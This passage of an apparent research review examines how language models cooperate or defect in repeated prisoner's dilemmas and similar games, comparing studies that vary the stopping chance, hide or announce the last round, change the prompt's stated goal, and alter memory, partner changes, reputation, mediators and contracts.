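| 0.2 | 15 | 16.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7.3 | 6 |

GPT-5 began with almost the same weakness as Claude. When the stopping chance reached 0.5, it cut its cooperation after mutual defection from 100 to 64 per cent. This lowers a constant defector's expected total from 7.3 to about 6.9, which is still more than the 6 points from cooperating. Grim trigger only just deters defection at this threshold, so any forgiveness lets a defector score more than a cooperator. GPT-4o's occasional cooperation after mutual defection leaves it in equilibrium at a stopping chance of 0.2 but not at 0.5.

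Gemini failed for a different reason. A strategy that chooses at random between two moves can be in equilibrium only if both moves are equally good replies to it. At a stopping chance of 0.2, Gemini opened with cooperation only about half the time, but a player facing it would do better by always opening with cooperation. The resulting loss was small. Of a million strategies that Pal and colleagues generated at random, only 0.04 per cent earned more against Gemini's strategy than Gemini's strategy earned against itself. The figure was 34 per cent for GPT-5 and 50 per cent for Claude.

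Equilibrium play is therefore a poor measure of whether a model understood the stopping chance. Llama's answers counted as equilibrium play because grim trigger is an equilibrium strategy at every value Pal and colleagues tried, but the same answers would not have counted at a stopping chance of 0.6. Departing from equilibrium also lowers a model's payoff only if an opponent takes advantage of it. Pal and colleagues ran 15 tournaments among the strategies they had inferred, each under different conditions, and Claude's came first in 12.

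### A stated chance compared with a fixed length

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated Dal Bó's 2005 experiment on random and known endings, replacing the students with six language models. They kept most of the original instructions, including the four-sided die, and told each model that it was an undergraduate at the University of California, Los Angeles. Four copies of each model played games with either a stated δ (0, 0.5 or 0.75) or a known length (one, two or four rounds).

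In this experiment, mutual cooperation paid 65 points, mutual defection 35, defecting on a cooperator 100 and cooperating with a defector 10. Grim trigger's threshold is therefore 35/65, or about 0.54. The experiment tested values of δ on both sides of this threshold, so steady cooperation is impossible in equilibrium at 0.5 but possible at 0.75. The table shows cooperation over all rounds, in per cent.

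| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 | One round | Two rounds | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 27 | 38 | 10 | 10 | 21 |
| All six models | 33 | 38 | 38 | 16 | 21 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 99 | 38 | 25 | 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63 | 65 | 66 | 25 | 38 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 48 | 37 | 22 | 38 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 | 14 | 13 | 25 | 21 |
| o1 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
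| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

People cooperated more when δ rose from 0.5 to 0.75, but the models did not. On average, the models cooperated more with a random ending than with a known length. This is not good evidence that they responded to the shadow of the future, because the difference was already there when δ was 0. A game with δ = 0 always ends after one round, so it is the same as a game with a known length of one round. People treated the two alike, while the models cooperated twice as often in the version with a stated chance of stopping.

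That gap comes almost entirely from the two Claude models. The other four cooperated about 9 per cent of the time on average in both versions of the one-round game. In the two longer games, they averaged 20 and 14 per cent with a random ending, compared with 16 and 18 per cent with a known length. These four models' results show little sign that a random ending encouraged cooperation.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that language about the future makes models cooperate even when the stated numbers give them no reason to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results fit that explanation well. The two models built for step-by-step reasoning, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, nearly always defected, and Zheng and colleagues say they found the equilibrium of the one-round game. But they also defected when δ was 0.75, where cooperation and constant defection can both be equilibria. Defecting there wasn't an error, but it gives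 no evidence that they took δ into account.

Each model made only about 32 decisions in the one-round games, so a difference of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance. The study also copied its instructions from a well-known experiment, which makes it more likely that the models' training data included the design or even the results. Even so, the pooled results did not reproduce the pattern Dal Bó found in people.

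### How far one sentence can move a model

Pal and colleagues then added one of nine short instructions to their original prompt, which specified only "several rounds". The table shows first-round cooperation, in per cent, for five of the instructions.

| Added instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
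| "Maximize your own number of points." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| "Think about winning." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 22 |
| "Be a saint." | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Some of these instructions change the game. Defection is the right response to the third, because a player who wants to finish ahead of her opponent has no reason to cooperate. The instruction to maximise points is more informative because it changed neither the payoffs nor the length of the game, and the original prompt already described the final reward as the total number of points. Yet adding it took Claude from always cooperating in the first round to always defecting. Raising the stopping chance from 0.01 to 0.5 had not changed any of Claude's recorded counts.

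Constant defection is also an equilibrium, so Claude's response to the instruction to maximise its points isn't irrational in itself. The instruction may have changed its prediction of the other agent's moves. But the effect varies by model and perhaps by prompt. GPT-5 and Llama kept cooperating when given the same instruction. The models in Payne and Alloui-Cros's longer games, whose prompts set the same goal, also kept cooperating.

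A single instruction can also change how a model treats a partner it has just exploited. With no added instruction, Claude always cooperated after defecting against a partner who had cooperated. When Pal and colleagues added "Play like a pro", it did so only 10 per cent of the time. The wording of an agent's goal may therefore predict its behaviour in a repeated game better than the stated chance of another round.

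### Calculation, recall or a fixed disposition

Gemini provides the best evidence of calculation. Two versions, tested by different researchers with different prompts, cooperated less when the game was likely to stop soon, and one of them nearly always mentioned the horizon in its rationales when it defected. GPT-5's more limited adjustment also suggests calculation, as does *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026). That experiment used a donation game, in which one player can accept a loss to give another a larger benefit. It gave agents discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, which have the same mathematical role as δ. Most models cooperated more as the factor rose, especially those built for reasoning.

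Other results suggest that the models responded in the right direction without making an exact calculation. In another of Pal and colleagues' experiments, mutual defection paid 10 points, the same as mutual cooperation, while cooperating with a defector paid nothing. Cooperation therefore carried a risk and offered no gain. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still each cooperated in all 50 first-round trials, while GPT-5 did so in 8 and Gemini in 14.

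In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a ten-round game by 0.1, 1 or 10, and found that models cooperated more at the two higher scales than at the lowest. Claude 3.5 Haiku's cooperation rate rose by about 25 percentage points, while Mistral Large's barely changed. The language of the prompt also mattered, with the largest swing in French. In theory, a player who wants the best expected total should behave the same in all three versions, since the gains and losses from defecting keep the same proportions. People also respond to the size of the stakes, so the result departs from the theory but not necessarily from human behaviour.

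Several models seem to respond to the kind of game they are in without using the stated chance of stopping. In Pal and colleagues' original experiment, Llama often cooperated after a defection. When they stated a stopping chance, even one of 0.01, it switched to grim trigger, and larger chances made almost no difference. Pal and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Elif Akata and others found a more extreme reaction in GPT-4, which defected in every round when given any stopping chance, however small.

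Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, proposes that models retrieve a response associated with a category of game. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in a public goods game, where four players choose how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. The largest instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens per round when given a continuation probability than when given a fixed number of rounds. Smaller models' contributions did not differ between the two conditions. But the largest model's contributions generally did not depend on the round, and Teo concludes that it responded to the category "indefinite game" without working through the consequences. The study can't rule out that the model made a rough calculation once at the start, which would also produce a steady contribution.

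Other models appear to have a fixed disposition to cooperate. Llama 3.3 70B is the clearest case because it cooperated even when Pal and colleagues ruled out any further interaction. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that the same model, when not asked to reason first, cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma however much of the history it could see. Changing partners after each round should also weaken the incentive to cooperate for the sake of future rounds. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), shuffling partners reduced people's cooperation from 56 to 29 per cent, while the largest drop for any model was about 5 percentage points. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, likewise found that δ made little difference when agents simply repeated a game.

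Language models probably differ in how they respond to a stated chance of stopping. Gemini uses the chance in some way, GPT-5 uses it when deciding whether to forgive, and Llama and GPT-4o mini mostly cooperate regardless. These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at calculating. The prompt in a later experiment, *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), gives agents a 70 per cent chance of another round, but testing a single value can't show whether they would respond to a different one.

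A better test would change the threshold for cooperation while keeping the chance of stopping fixed. With the standard payoffs and a δ of 0.6, steady cooperation can be an equilibrium. If the payoff for mutual defection rises from 1 to 2, grim trigger's threshold rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and steady cooperation can no longer be an equilibrium. This should change the behaviour of an agent that compares the gain from defecting with its later cost, but not of one that only recognises a repeated game with a good chance of continuing.

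## How language models play when the last round is announced and when it is hidden

Two experiments compared how language models play when the last round is announced and when it is hidden. Both changed what the prompt said about the length of the game and kept the other rules the same. Announcing the last round made almost no difference in one experiment but ended cooperation in every game in the other.

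### Ten rounds, or at least ten

Besides testing single moves, Pal and colleagues had their five models play whole games. Each model played the other four and a copy of itself, for 15 pairings in total. The prompt contained the standard payoffs, the current round number, the full history and an instruction to answer with a single letter. One version gave the length of the interaction as 10 rounds, and the other gave it as "at least 10 rounds", which is a hidden horizon with a known minimum, like the one in Normann and Wallace's experiment.

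When the prompt said the game would last "at least 10 rounds", every model cooperated in every round. When it gave the exact length, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated throughout, but GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game it played and never earlier. These were the only 6 defections in the five models' 300 moves, so hiding the end raised cooperation from 98 to 100 per cent.

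There was so little defection to prevent that these games provide little evidence about how well hiding the end works. More surprisingly, four models gave up 2 points they could have gained by defecting in the last round. Pal and colleagues call this remarkable because defecting then requires no assumptions about the opponent.

Three of the four models, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, had always or usually defected in the single game, where the prompt ruled out any further interaction. They faced the same choice in the last of ten rounds but cooperated, so either the nine earlier rounds of cooperation or the description of a repeated game must have kept them cooperating. Llama had cooperated in the single game too, so its cooperation in round ten is unsurprising.

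GPT-5, run at a high reasoning-effort setting, found the best reply to the other four models. Nine rounds of mutual cooperation and one defection earned it 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. When it played a copy of itself, both defected in round ten and earned 28 points each. Either could have earned 30 by defecting from round nine. Embrey and colleagues found that people learn to defect earlier with practice. GPT-5 had no practice, and the prompt did not identify its opponent as a copy.

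Under the "at least" wording, round ten could have been the last, but GPT-5 cooperated in it. Cooperating against a partner playing grim trigger makes sense only if a player expects at least one more round on average, and the prompt gave no basis for estimating how many rounds remained. GPT-5 may have expected enough further rounds to justify cooperating, or it may defect only when it is certain that a round is the last.

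### A game that ends with the first defection

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, found a much larger effect in a game about war. In each period, two agents choose whether to attack or do nothing. The payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, with attack as defection. The best outcome for an agent is to attack while the other does nothing, followed by peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. The game always ended after ten periods. The prompt gave this exact number under the known horizon but mentioned only "an unknown number of periods" under the hidden horizon.

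Four models each played 20 games under each rule. The table shows the percentage of games in which a player attacked. The hidden-horizon figures for individual models were calculated from Chupilkin's averages, each of which leaves out one model.

| | Hidden horizon | Known horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 100 |
| All four | 65 | 100 |

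There were 28 more wars when the last round was announced than when it was hidden, and Sonnet accounted for 20 of them. The other three models attacked in 52 of 60 games even when they didn't know how long the game would last, so hiding the end did little to keep them peaceful.

Unlike an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, this game ends at the first attack, so the victim can't retaliate and the players can't return to peace. An attacker still gives up any peaceful periods that would have followed, but trusting a stranger is riskier than in the ordinary game. There, with standard payoffs, a player who cooperates with a defector in round one loses 1 point and can defect from then on. Here, a single misjudgement leaves her with the worst outcome and no chance to recover. GPT-5 gave this reason for attacking in the first period, and called attacking the "maximin, risk-dominant choice". A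 maximin choice is the one whose worst possible result is least bad.

When the end was hidden, 51 of the 52 wars began in period one and the other began in period two. The remaining 28 games stayed peaceful for all ten periods. When the end was known, 60 of the 80 wars began in period one and one began in period ten. Another 18 began between periods three and nine, and Chupilkin's overall average implies that these started around period eight. Most agents decided to attack at once, but the late attackers behaved rather like experienced people in games with a known end, who try to defect just before their partner does.

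It is hard to judge whether an immediate attack is a mistake under a hidden horizon, because the prompt ranked the outcomes without giving them values. An agent can't work out from a ranking how many periods of peace are worth one successful attack, or from the rules whether payoffs add up over time.

The ranking of the payoffs doesn't determine the best move under a known horizon either. Suppose payoffs add up and nobody earns anything after an attack. Both agents will attack in period ten and get P. In period nine, an agent whose partner holds back can attack and get T, or hold back and get R now and P in the next period. With the standard payoffs, attacking is better, by 5 to 4, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so both agents attack in period one. If T is 3.5, the ranking is unchanged, but holding back is better, by 4 to 3.5. Peace through period nine is then an equilibrium,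 even though both agents know when the game ends. This can't happen in the ordinary game, because a defector there still collects P in each later round.

This point does not appear in the rationales that Chupilkin quotes. Gemini wrote that it would "use backward induction" and worked from period ten to period one. GPT-5 wrote that attacking "weakly dominates in every period". That claim is too strong even for an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, where constant defection does badly against grim trigger. Both models may have been applying a textbook result to a game with a different rule. Announcing the last round clearly changed what they did, but the quoted rationales look more like recall of that result than a calculation for this game.

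There are other reasons for caution about the rationales. The prompt listed the action before the reasoning, so an agent that filled in the fields in order wrote its explanation after its choice. Chupilkin sorted the explanations by recurring phrases and classed 27 per cent as backward induction when the end was known, against 1 per cent when it was hidden. In about half of the explanations under the hidden horizon, agents argued for cooperating because the end was unknown. That share mostly reflects one model, Sonnet, whose 20 peaceful games supplied about 400 of the roughly 670 explanations. Agents wrote an explanation every period, so a peaceful game produced 20 of them and a game with an immediate attack produced two.

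### The last of ten announced rounds

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. The prompts for the ten-round games stated the total length and the current round, as in "round 1 of 10". No version hid the last round, so the experiment can't measure the effect of hiding it. But it does show which models stop cooperating in the last round, and those models might cooperate more if the end were hidden.

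The table shows how often some of the models cooperated, in per cent.

| | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Affonso divides the models into those that still cooperate in the last round (such as Opus 4.6), those that cooperate until the last round and then defect (such as Gemini 3 Pro), and those that defect throughout (such as GPT-5 Nano). Some models fit none of these groups. Sonnet 4.5 lost about half its cooperation in round ten. GPT-4.1 stopped cooperating as completely as Gemini 3 Pro did, but the second group requires more than 50 per cent cooperation in round nine, which GPT-4.1 did not reach.

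Opus 4.6 was more cooperative than its last-round cooperation rate of 57 per cent suggests. Affonso had the most capable models play only against fixed programs, some of which often defected. Over all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection. An agent with those two rates would cooperate in 57 per cent of last rounds if about 59 per cent of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. Most of its defections in round ten were therefore probably retaliation, as in any other round.

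Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro's collapse in cooperation to the equilibrium that Kreps and colleagues described, in which a player builds a reputation for cooperating and exploits it near the end. A simpler explanation fits equally well, because an agent that noticed only that nothing follows round ten would show the same drop without any theory of what its opponent believes. GPT-5 followed the same pattern in Pal and colleagues' games, and both models took only the first step of backward induction.

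For a model like Gemini 3 Pro, hiding the end might preserve cooperation in only one round. If Gemini had cooperated as often in round ten as in round nine, its average cooperation rate over the whole game would have risen from 56 to 62 per cent. Hiding the end would preserve little or no cooperation in Opus 4.6, which does not cooperate less in the last round, or in GPT-5 Nano, which almost never cooperates. These estimates assume that hiding the end would not change play in the first nine rounds, but it clearly changed Sonnet's play in earlier rounds of Chupilkin's game.

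The rates are also less precise than they appear in the table. They combine ten games, only four of which are prisoner's dilemmas. In two of the others, defection is not the dominant choice even in the last round. In one of these, players decide whether to visit a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't crowded, and in the other they decide how much to take from a shared resource that collapses if they take too much. The most capable models played each opponent only once in each game, so Opus 4.6 played 72 matches and Gemini 3 Pro played 61.

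### Why cooperate when nothing follows?

Affonso reports that people usually cooperate only 10 to 20 per cent of the time in a last round that they know about, so the Claude models stand out for cooperating more often. Affonso suggests that training may have led these models to value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that their rationales mention fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten. But Affonso also accepts that the models may not be inclined to use backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate.

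Whether to hide the last round depends partly on why a model cooperates when the round is announced. If the model values cooperation, its partners can rely on it even then, so the round doesn't need to be hidden. If it has only failed to think about the end, a stronger model, or the same model given a more pointed prompt, might start defecting.

In one version of the public goods experiment, Teo told the models, "This is the final round." Each token a player contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens whatever the others did. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, still contributed its usual amount at every sampling temperature but one, and Teo treats the exception as noise. People playing the same game cut their contributions by about 0.9 tokens a round, while the models' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose.

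A model might ignore the reminder because it values cooperation or because it can't make use of the information. Teo prefers the second explanation. The same model had contributed more when the game had an indefinite end. Theory recommends this because a known final round weakens the incentive to cooperate, but the model ignored the final round. It wasn't responding to a longer game either, since the indefinite version continued with probability 0.8 and so lasted five rounds on average, half as long as the fixed one. Teo also wrote a third prompt that mentioned only "a series of rounds", which is the closest of the three to a hidden horizon, but reports results only for the other two.

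A third possibility is that these models follow a rule of returning cooperation in every round, including the last. When Teo told the largest model how much the others would contribute on average, it raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token from them, much as people do. Opus 4.6's two rates show an even stronger tendency to copy its opponent. Such a rule could also explain why Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o defected in Pal and colleagues' single game, where they had no earlier cooperation to return, but cooperated in round ten of ten.

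Teo suggests that backward induction may emerge only in larger models than the ones in that study. Affonso's results show that size can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6, the most expensive model to run in that experiment, had no last-round drop in cooperation, while GPT-4.1 had a steep one. Researchers could learn more by asking a model, just before its last move, which choice earns more points. If it answered correctly and still cooperated, it could not have overlooked the incentive to defect.

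### A hidden length that the paper described as known

Judging whether a model should have cooperated requires an accurate account of what it knew. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) corrects its own first version on this point. Seven models had played 400 repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the standard payoffs, exchanging messages before each move. The first version described a random length between 7 and 15 rounds, with an upper bound that the players knew. Backward induction from a commonly known bound predicts constant defection, so the first version compared the models' cooperation with that prediction.

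The code actually ran every game for exactly 15 rounds, and the prompt gave the current round number but not the game's length. Players who know of no limit can cooperate in equilibrium if they expect the game to last long enough. The correction did not change the models' moves, but a cooperation rate of about 90 per cent no longer counted as a departure from equilibrium.

A second error had created a false end-game effect. The experiment allowed each model 1,024 tokens per answer. Some models used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the program recorded each empty answer as a defection. This happened in 78 per cent of Kimi K2's moves. In the recorded data, cooperation fell to 76 per cent as the games went on. Excluding empty answers, it was 94.5 per cent in rounds one and two, 89.4 per cent in rounds nine and ten, and 89.5 per cent in the last five rounds. If about 15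 per cent of late moves were empty answers, they would account for the whole difference between 76 and 89.5 per cent.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew their first version's claim that Kimi K2 showed "strategic defection timing". Kimi K2 had never lost to or tied with any of the other six models, because its failures to answer were counted as defections while the others mostly cooperated. This kind of error is a particular danger in research on end-games. If the history in the prompt gets longer every round, a model may run out of room more often late in the game, and its missing answers can look like deliberate defection. Affonso avoided the problem by excluding unreadable answers, which made up less than 1 per cent of the total.

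After the corrections, the experiment shows that models can sustain cooperation for 15 rounds when the last round is hidden. It doesn't show that hiding the last round caused the cooperation, because no group knew how many rounds there would be and every group could exchange messages.

### Do models guess when the end will come?

People often defect in a round they guess will be the last. Models could do the same, since the prompts in all three hidden-horizon experiments showed the current round number. A model trained on published experiments might have learned to treat round ten as the last, because ten rounds is a common length in this research.

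The best evidence that a model guessed when the game would end comes from a three-player version of Chupilkin's game, also with a hidden last round. In one rationale, Sonnet called period ten a "natural focal point" for the players to defect together. Of the 65 wars in this version, 59 began in period one, but two began in period ten. The code did stop the game after period ten, although this was not in the prompt.

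Other results suggest the opposite. In the two-player version, 28 games reached period ten, and no player attacked in that period. Under Pal and colleagues' "at least" wording, round ten was the first that could have been the last, and every model cooperated in it. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's games, cooperation was practically the same in rounds nine and ten as in the next five. That average over seven models could hide one that defected in round ten, but there is no general sign that the models expected the game to stop there.

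If models rarely guess when a game will end, hiding the last round might protect cooperation better among them than among people. But many of these models also cooperate in a last round that they know about, so their cooperation in a possible last round does not show whether they are guessing. GPT-5 provides better evidence because it defected in round ten when the prompt made clear that this was the last round, and cooperated when it only might have been.

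### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in much more than what the models are told about the length of the game. The table compares their designs. The row for Affonso covers only the most capable models, because the smaller ones also played against each other.

| | Payoffs | Opponents | After a defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Points | Five language models | Play continues |
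| Chupilkin | A ranking | A copy of the same model | The game ends |
| Affonso | Points | Fixed programs | Play continues |
| Teo | Tokens | Three copies of the same model | Play continues |
| Pechon-Elkins and Chun | Points | Seven language models | Play continues |

GPT-5 played in both studies that directly compared announced and hidden last rounds. When the last round was hidden, it cooperated in every round of Pal and colleagues' games but attacked in 19 of its 20 games in Chupilkin's study. A difference between model generations can't explain these opposite results. The rules are a more likely cause, since players in Pal and colleagues' games accumulated points and could retaliate, while Chupilkin's game gave only a ranking and ended at the first attack.

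The wording may have contributed, since one prompt called the choices L and R and the other called them "attack" and "do nothing". Pechon-Elkins and Chun found in a separate bluffing game that the effect of wording can vary a lot between models. When they replaced a narrative description of the rules with a more formal one, GPT-4o mini's rate of bluffing with a weak hand rose from 8 to 67 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed at 59 per cent.

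The goal stated in the prompt can affect cooperation more than announcing the last round does. The announcement changed nothing for most of Pal and colleagues' models, but the instruction to maximise their own points had made three of the five defect from the first round. Chupilkin's prompt set no explicit goal, but it labelled one outcome "best" and never mentioned a total, which may have led the models to aim for that single outcome.

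Some results look further apart than they are because the models faced different opponents. Affonso's models often had a defection to retaliate against, but the models in Pal and colleagues' games met none before round ten.

Newer models aren't consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. Among the smaller models in Affonso's experiment, which all faced the same range of opponents, cooperation fell from 50 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent for its GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for its Gemini 3 Flash. The older Google model defected so often that its last round hardly mattered. The newer one cooperated for most of the game and then dropped sharply at the end, so an organiser who switched to it from the older model would gain a reason to hide the last round.

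## Memory, changing partners and reputation

When the last round is hidden, players still have future payoffs to protect. But a later round can restrain a player only if her partner can use it to respond to what she does now. In most of the games so far, partners could easily do this because the same two players stayed together and could see each other's earlier moves. In other settings, the two may never meet again, the partner may not recognise her, or the partner may have forgotten what she did.

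Suppose both players use grim trigger with the standard payoffs, and the link between a player and her past defections survives from one round to the next with probability r. Once the link breaks, her partner treats her as a stranger and cooperates again. Defecting still gains her 2 points at once, but it costs her 2 points a round only while the link lasts. The earlier calculation then holds with δ × r in place of δ, so cooperating is at least as good when

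δ × r ≥ 1/2

With δ at 0.9, r must be at least 5/9, or about 56 per cent. But r depends on meeting again, recognition and memory all working. If each works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, r is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51. Then δ × r is 0.46, and defection yields more than cooperation even though the game lasts ten rounds on average.

A player may also deliberately break the link to its past actions, for example by opening a new account. With δ at 0.9, a player gains by defecting and starting again under a new name whenever it loses less than about 2.2 points by getting that name. Partners can protect themselves by defecting against every newcomer for a while, but this also lowers the payoffs of honest newcomers.

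### Agents that restart, multiply or give way to new versions

A person's memory, name and stake in the future normally stay together. In an AI agent they can come apart.

Many language-model agents start each session with no record of earlier ones, unless their operator stores a record and puts it in the prompt. An agent without records can still have a reason to cooperate if it cares about the points it will earn in later sessions and knows that its partner keeps records, because the partner can retaliate in a later session. But the agent itself cannot retaliate for anything that happened in an earlier session. A partner who knows this can defect in the last round of every session and meet a friendly agent again at the start of the next. If neither side keeps records, each session is a separate game, no matter how often the two meet.

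*The Memory Curse*, by Jiayuan Liu and colleagues, includes a similar condition. Copies of the same model played each other repeatedly, and the prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round with the same partner. When the agents could see none of the earlier rounds, seven models cooperated in an average of 43 per cent of prisoner's dilemma moves, ranging from 3 to 82 per cent. When they could see only the previous round, all seven cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time. A very high chance of another round therefore led to much less cooperation on its own than it did with one round of memory.

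When an agent runs as many copies, a partner who has met one defecting copy must decide whether to treat the next copy as the same player. If the partner treats each copy as a stranger, a copy that runs for a single task has no future cooperation to lose. If the partner holds every copy responsible for what any of them does, retaliation comes sooner, but it deters a copy only if that copy cares about the others. Suppose an operator runs a hundred copies and retaliation falls on one of them at random. A copy that counts only its own points expects to lose a hundredth of the points that retaliation takes away, while one that counts its operator's total expects to lose all of them. Collective blame can also punish copies that would have cooperated, because copies with different instructions can behave very differently, as Claude did when Pal and colleagues added one sentence to its prompt.

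Replacing an agent with a new version can reintroduce a known last round. If the agent cares only about its own points and everyone knows when its operator will retire it, its partners can reason backward from that date. But the operator's interests usually continue after the agent is retired. If a successor takes over the agent's account, records and goal, partners have no such date to reason from, much as a firm's reputation can outlast its staff.

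An agent's record from before an update is useful to partners only if it helps predict how the new version will behave. In Affonso's experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated far less than the older GPT-4o mini, so a partner who trusted it because of the older model's record would do badly. Partners who expect such changes will give less weight to records from before an update, which gives the older version less reason to protect its own.

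### Keeping partners or changing them

Emanuel Tewolde, Xiao Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark *CoopEval* partly to measure how much cooperation declines when partners change. They tested six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning as two. The others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They instructed each model to maximise its own points and did not name the games in the prompts.

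The four games were a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a three-player public goods game, a traveller's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players receive that many points. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

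Tewolde and colleagues had the models play each game once, and then under several arrangements meant to support cooperation. In one, called repetition, the same players stayed together, had an 80 per cent chance of another round (δ = 0.8) and saw the previous three rounds. In another, called reputation, players met random partners each round and saw each new partner's recent record. A longer version of the record also covered that partner's past opponents and those opponents' own past opponents.

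The remaining two arrangements, mediators and contracts, do not depend on future rounds. A mediator is a third party that chooses moves for any player who delegates to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never earns less than defecting. A contract changes the payoffs by transferring points between the players. Here, defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating, so a contract that makes a defector give the other player 2 points makes cooperation the dominant choice. The models had to propose and vote on the mediators and contracts themselves.

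The table scales the average payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for each game are calculated from the raw payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
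| Reputation, short record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, long record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

In games played only once, nearly all the models almost always defected, including those that did not reason step by step. GPT-4o was the exception and cooperated about half the time outside the public goods game.

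Repetition averaged 0.59, but its effect varied widely between games. It worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game but recovered only about a third of the possible gain in the other two. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of those two games, which gave their partners a defection to retaliate against from the start. Retaliation is also hard to target among three players, because a player who stops contributing to a public good hurts the other contributor as well as the free-rider.

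Changing partners roughly halved the average payoff, even though the models could see each other's records. One reason is that they gained little from a good record, since the models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. They did punish bad records, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner who had just defected.

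Payoffs were lower with the longer record in all four games, although in theory it should have helped. If Anna sees that Ben defected against Carl, she needs to know whether Carl had defected earlier to tell exploitation from deserved punishment. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or the way they wrote it out, did more harm than good.

Mediators and contracts did best. Neither relies on later rounds, so a known last round would not undermine them. They do need a third party that both players trust or a way to enforce payments, which strangers may lack. They can also divide the gains unevenly. Under contracts, the Gemini model without reasoning averaged 1.14 on this scale, more than full cooperation alone would give it, while Claude averaged 0.56.

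### What changing δ did

Tewolde and colleagues also varied δ in the prisoner's dilemma. With repetition, the average payoff was 0.86 at a δ of 0.7, 0.77 at 0.8 and 0.84 at 0.9. Showing two or four past rounds instead of three made little difference either.

With these payoffs, grim trigger's threshold is 1/2 and the risk-based threshold is 2/3. All three values of δ were high enough to make cooperation both possible and the safer choice, so a player who calculated perfectly might have cooperated at all of them. The result therefore doesn't show that the models ignored the future.

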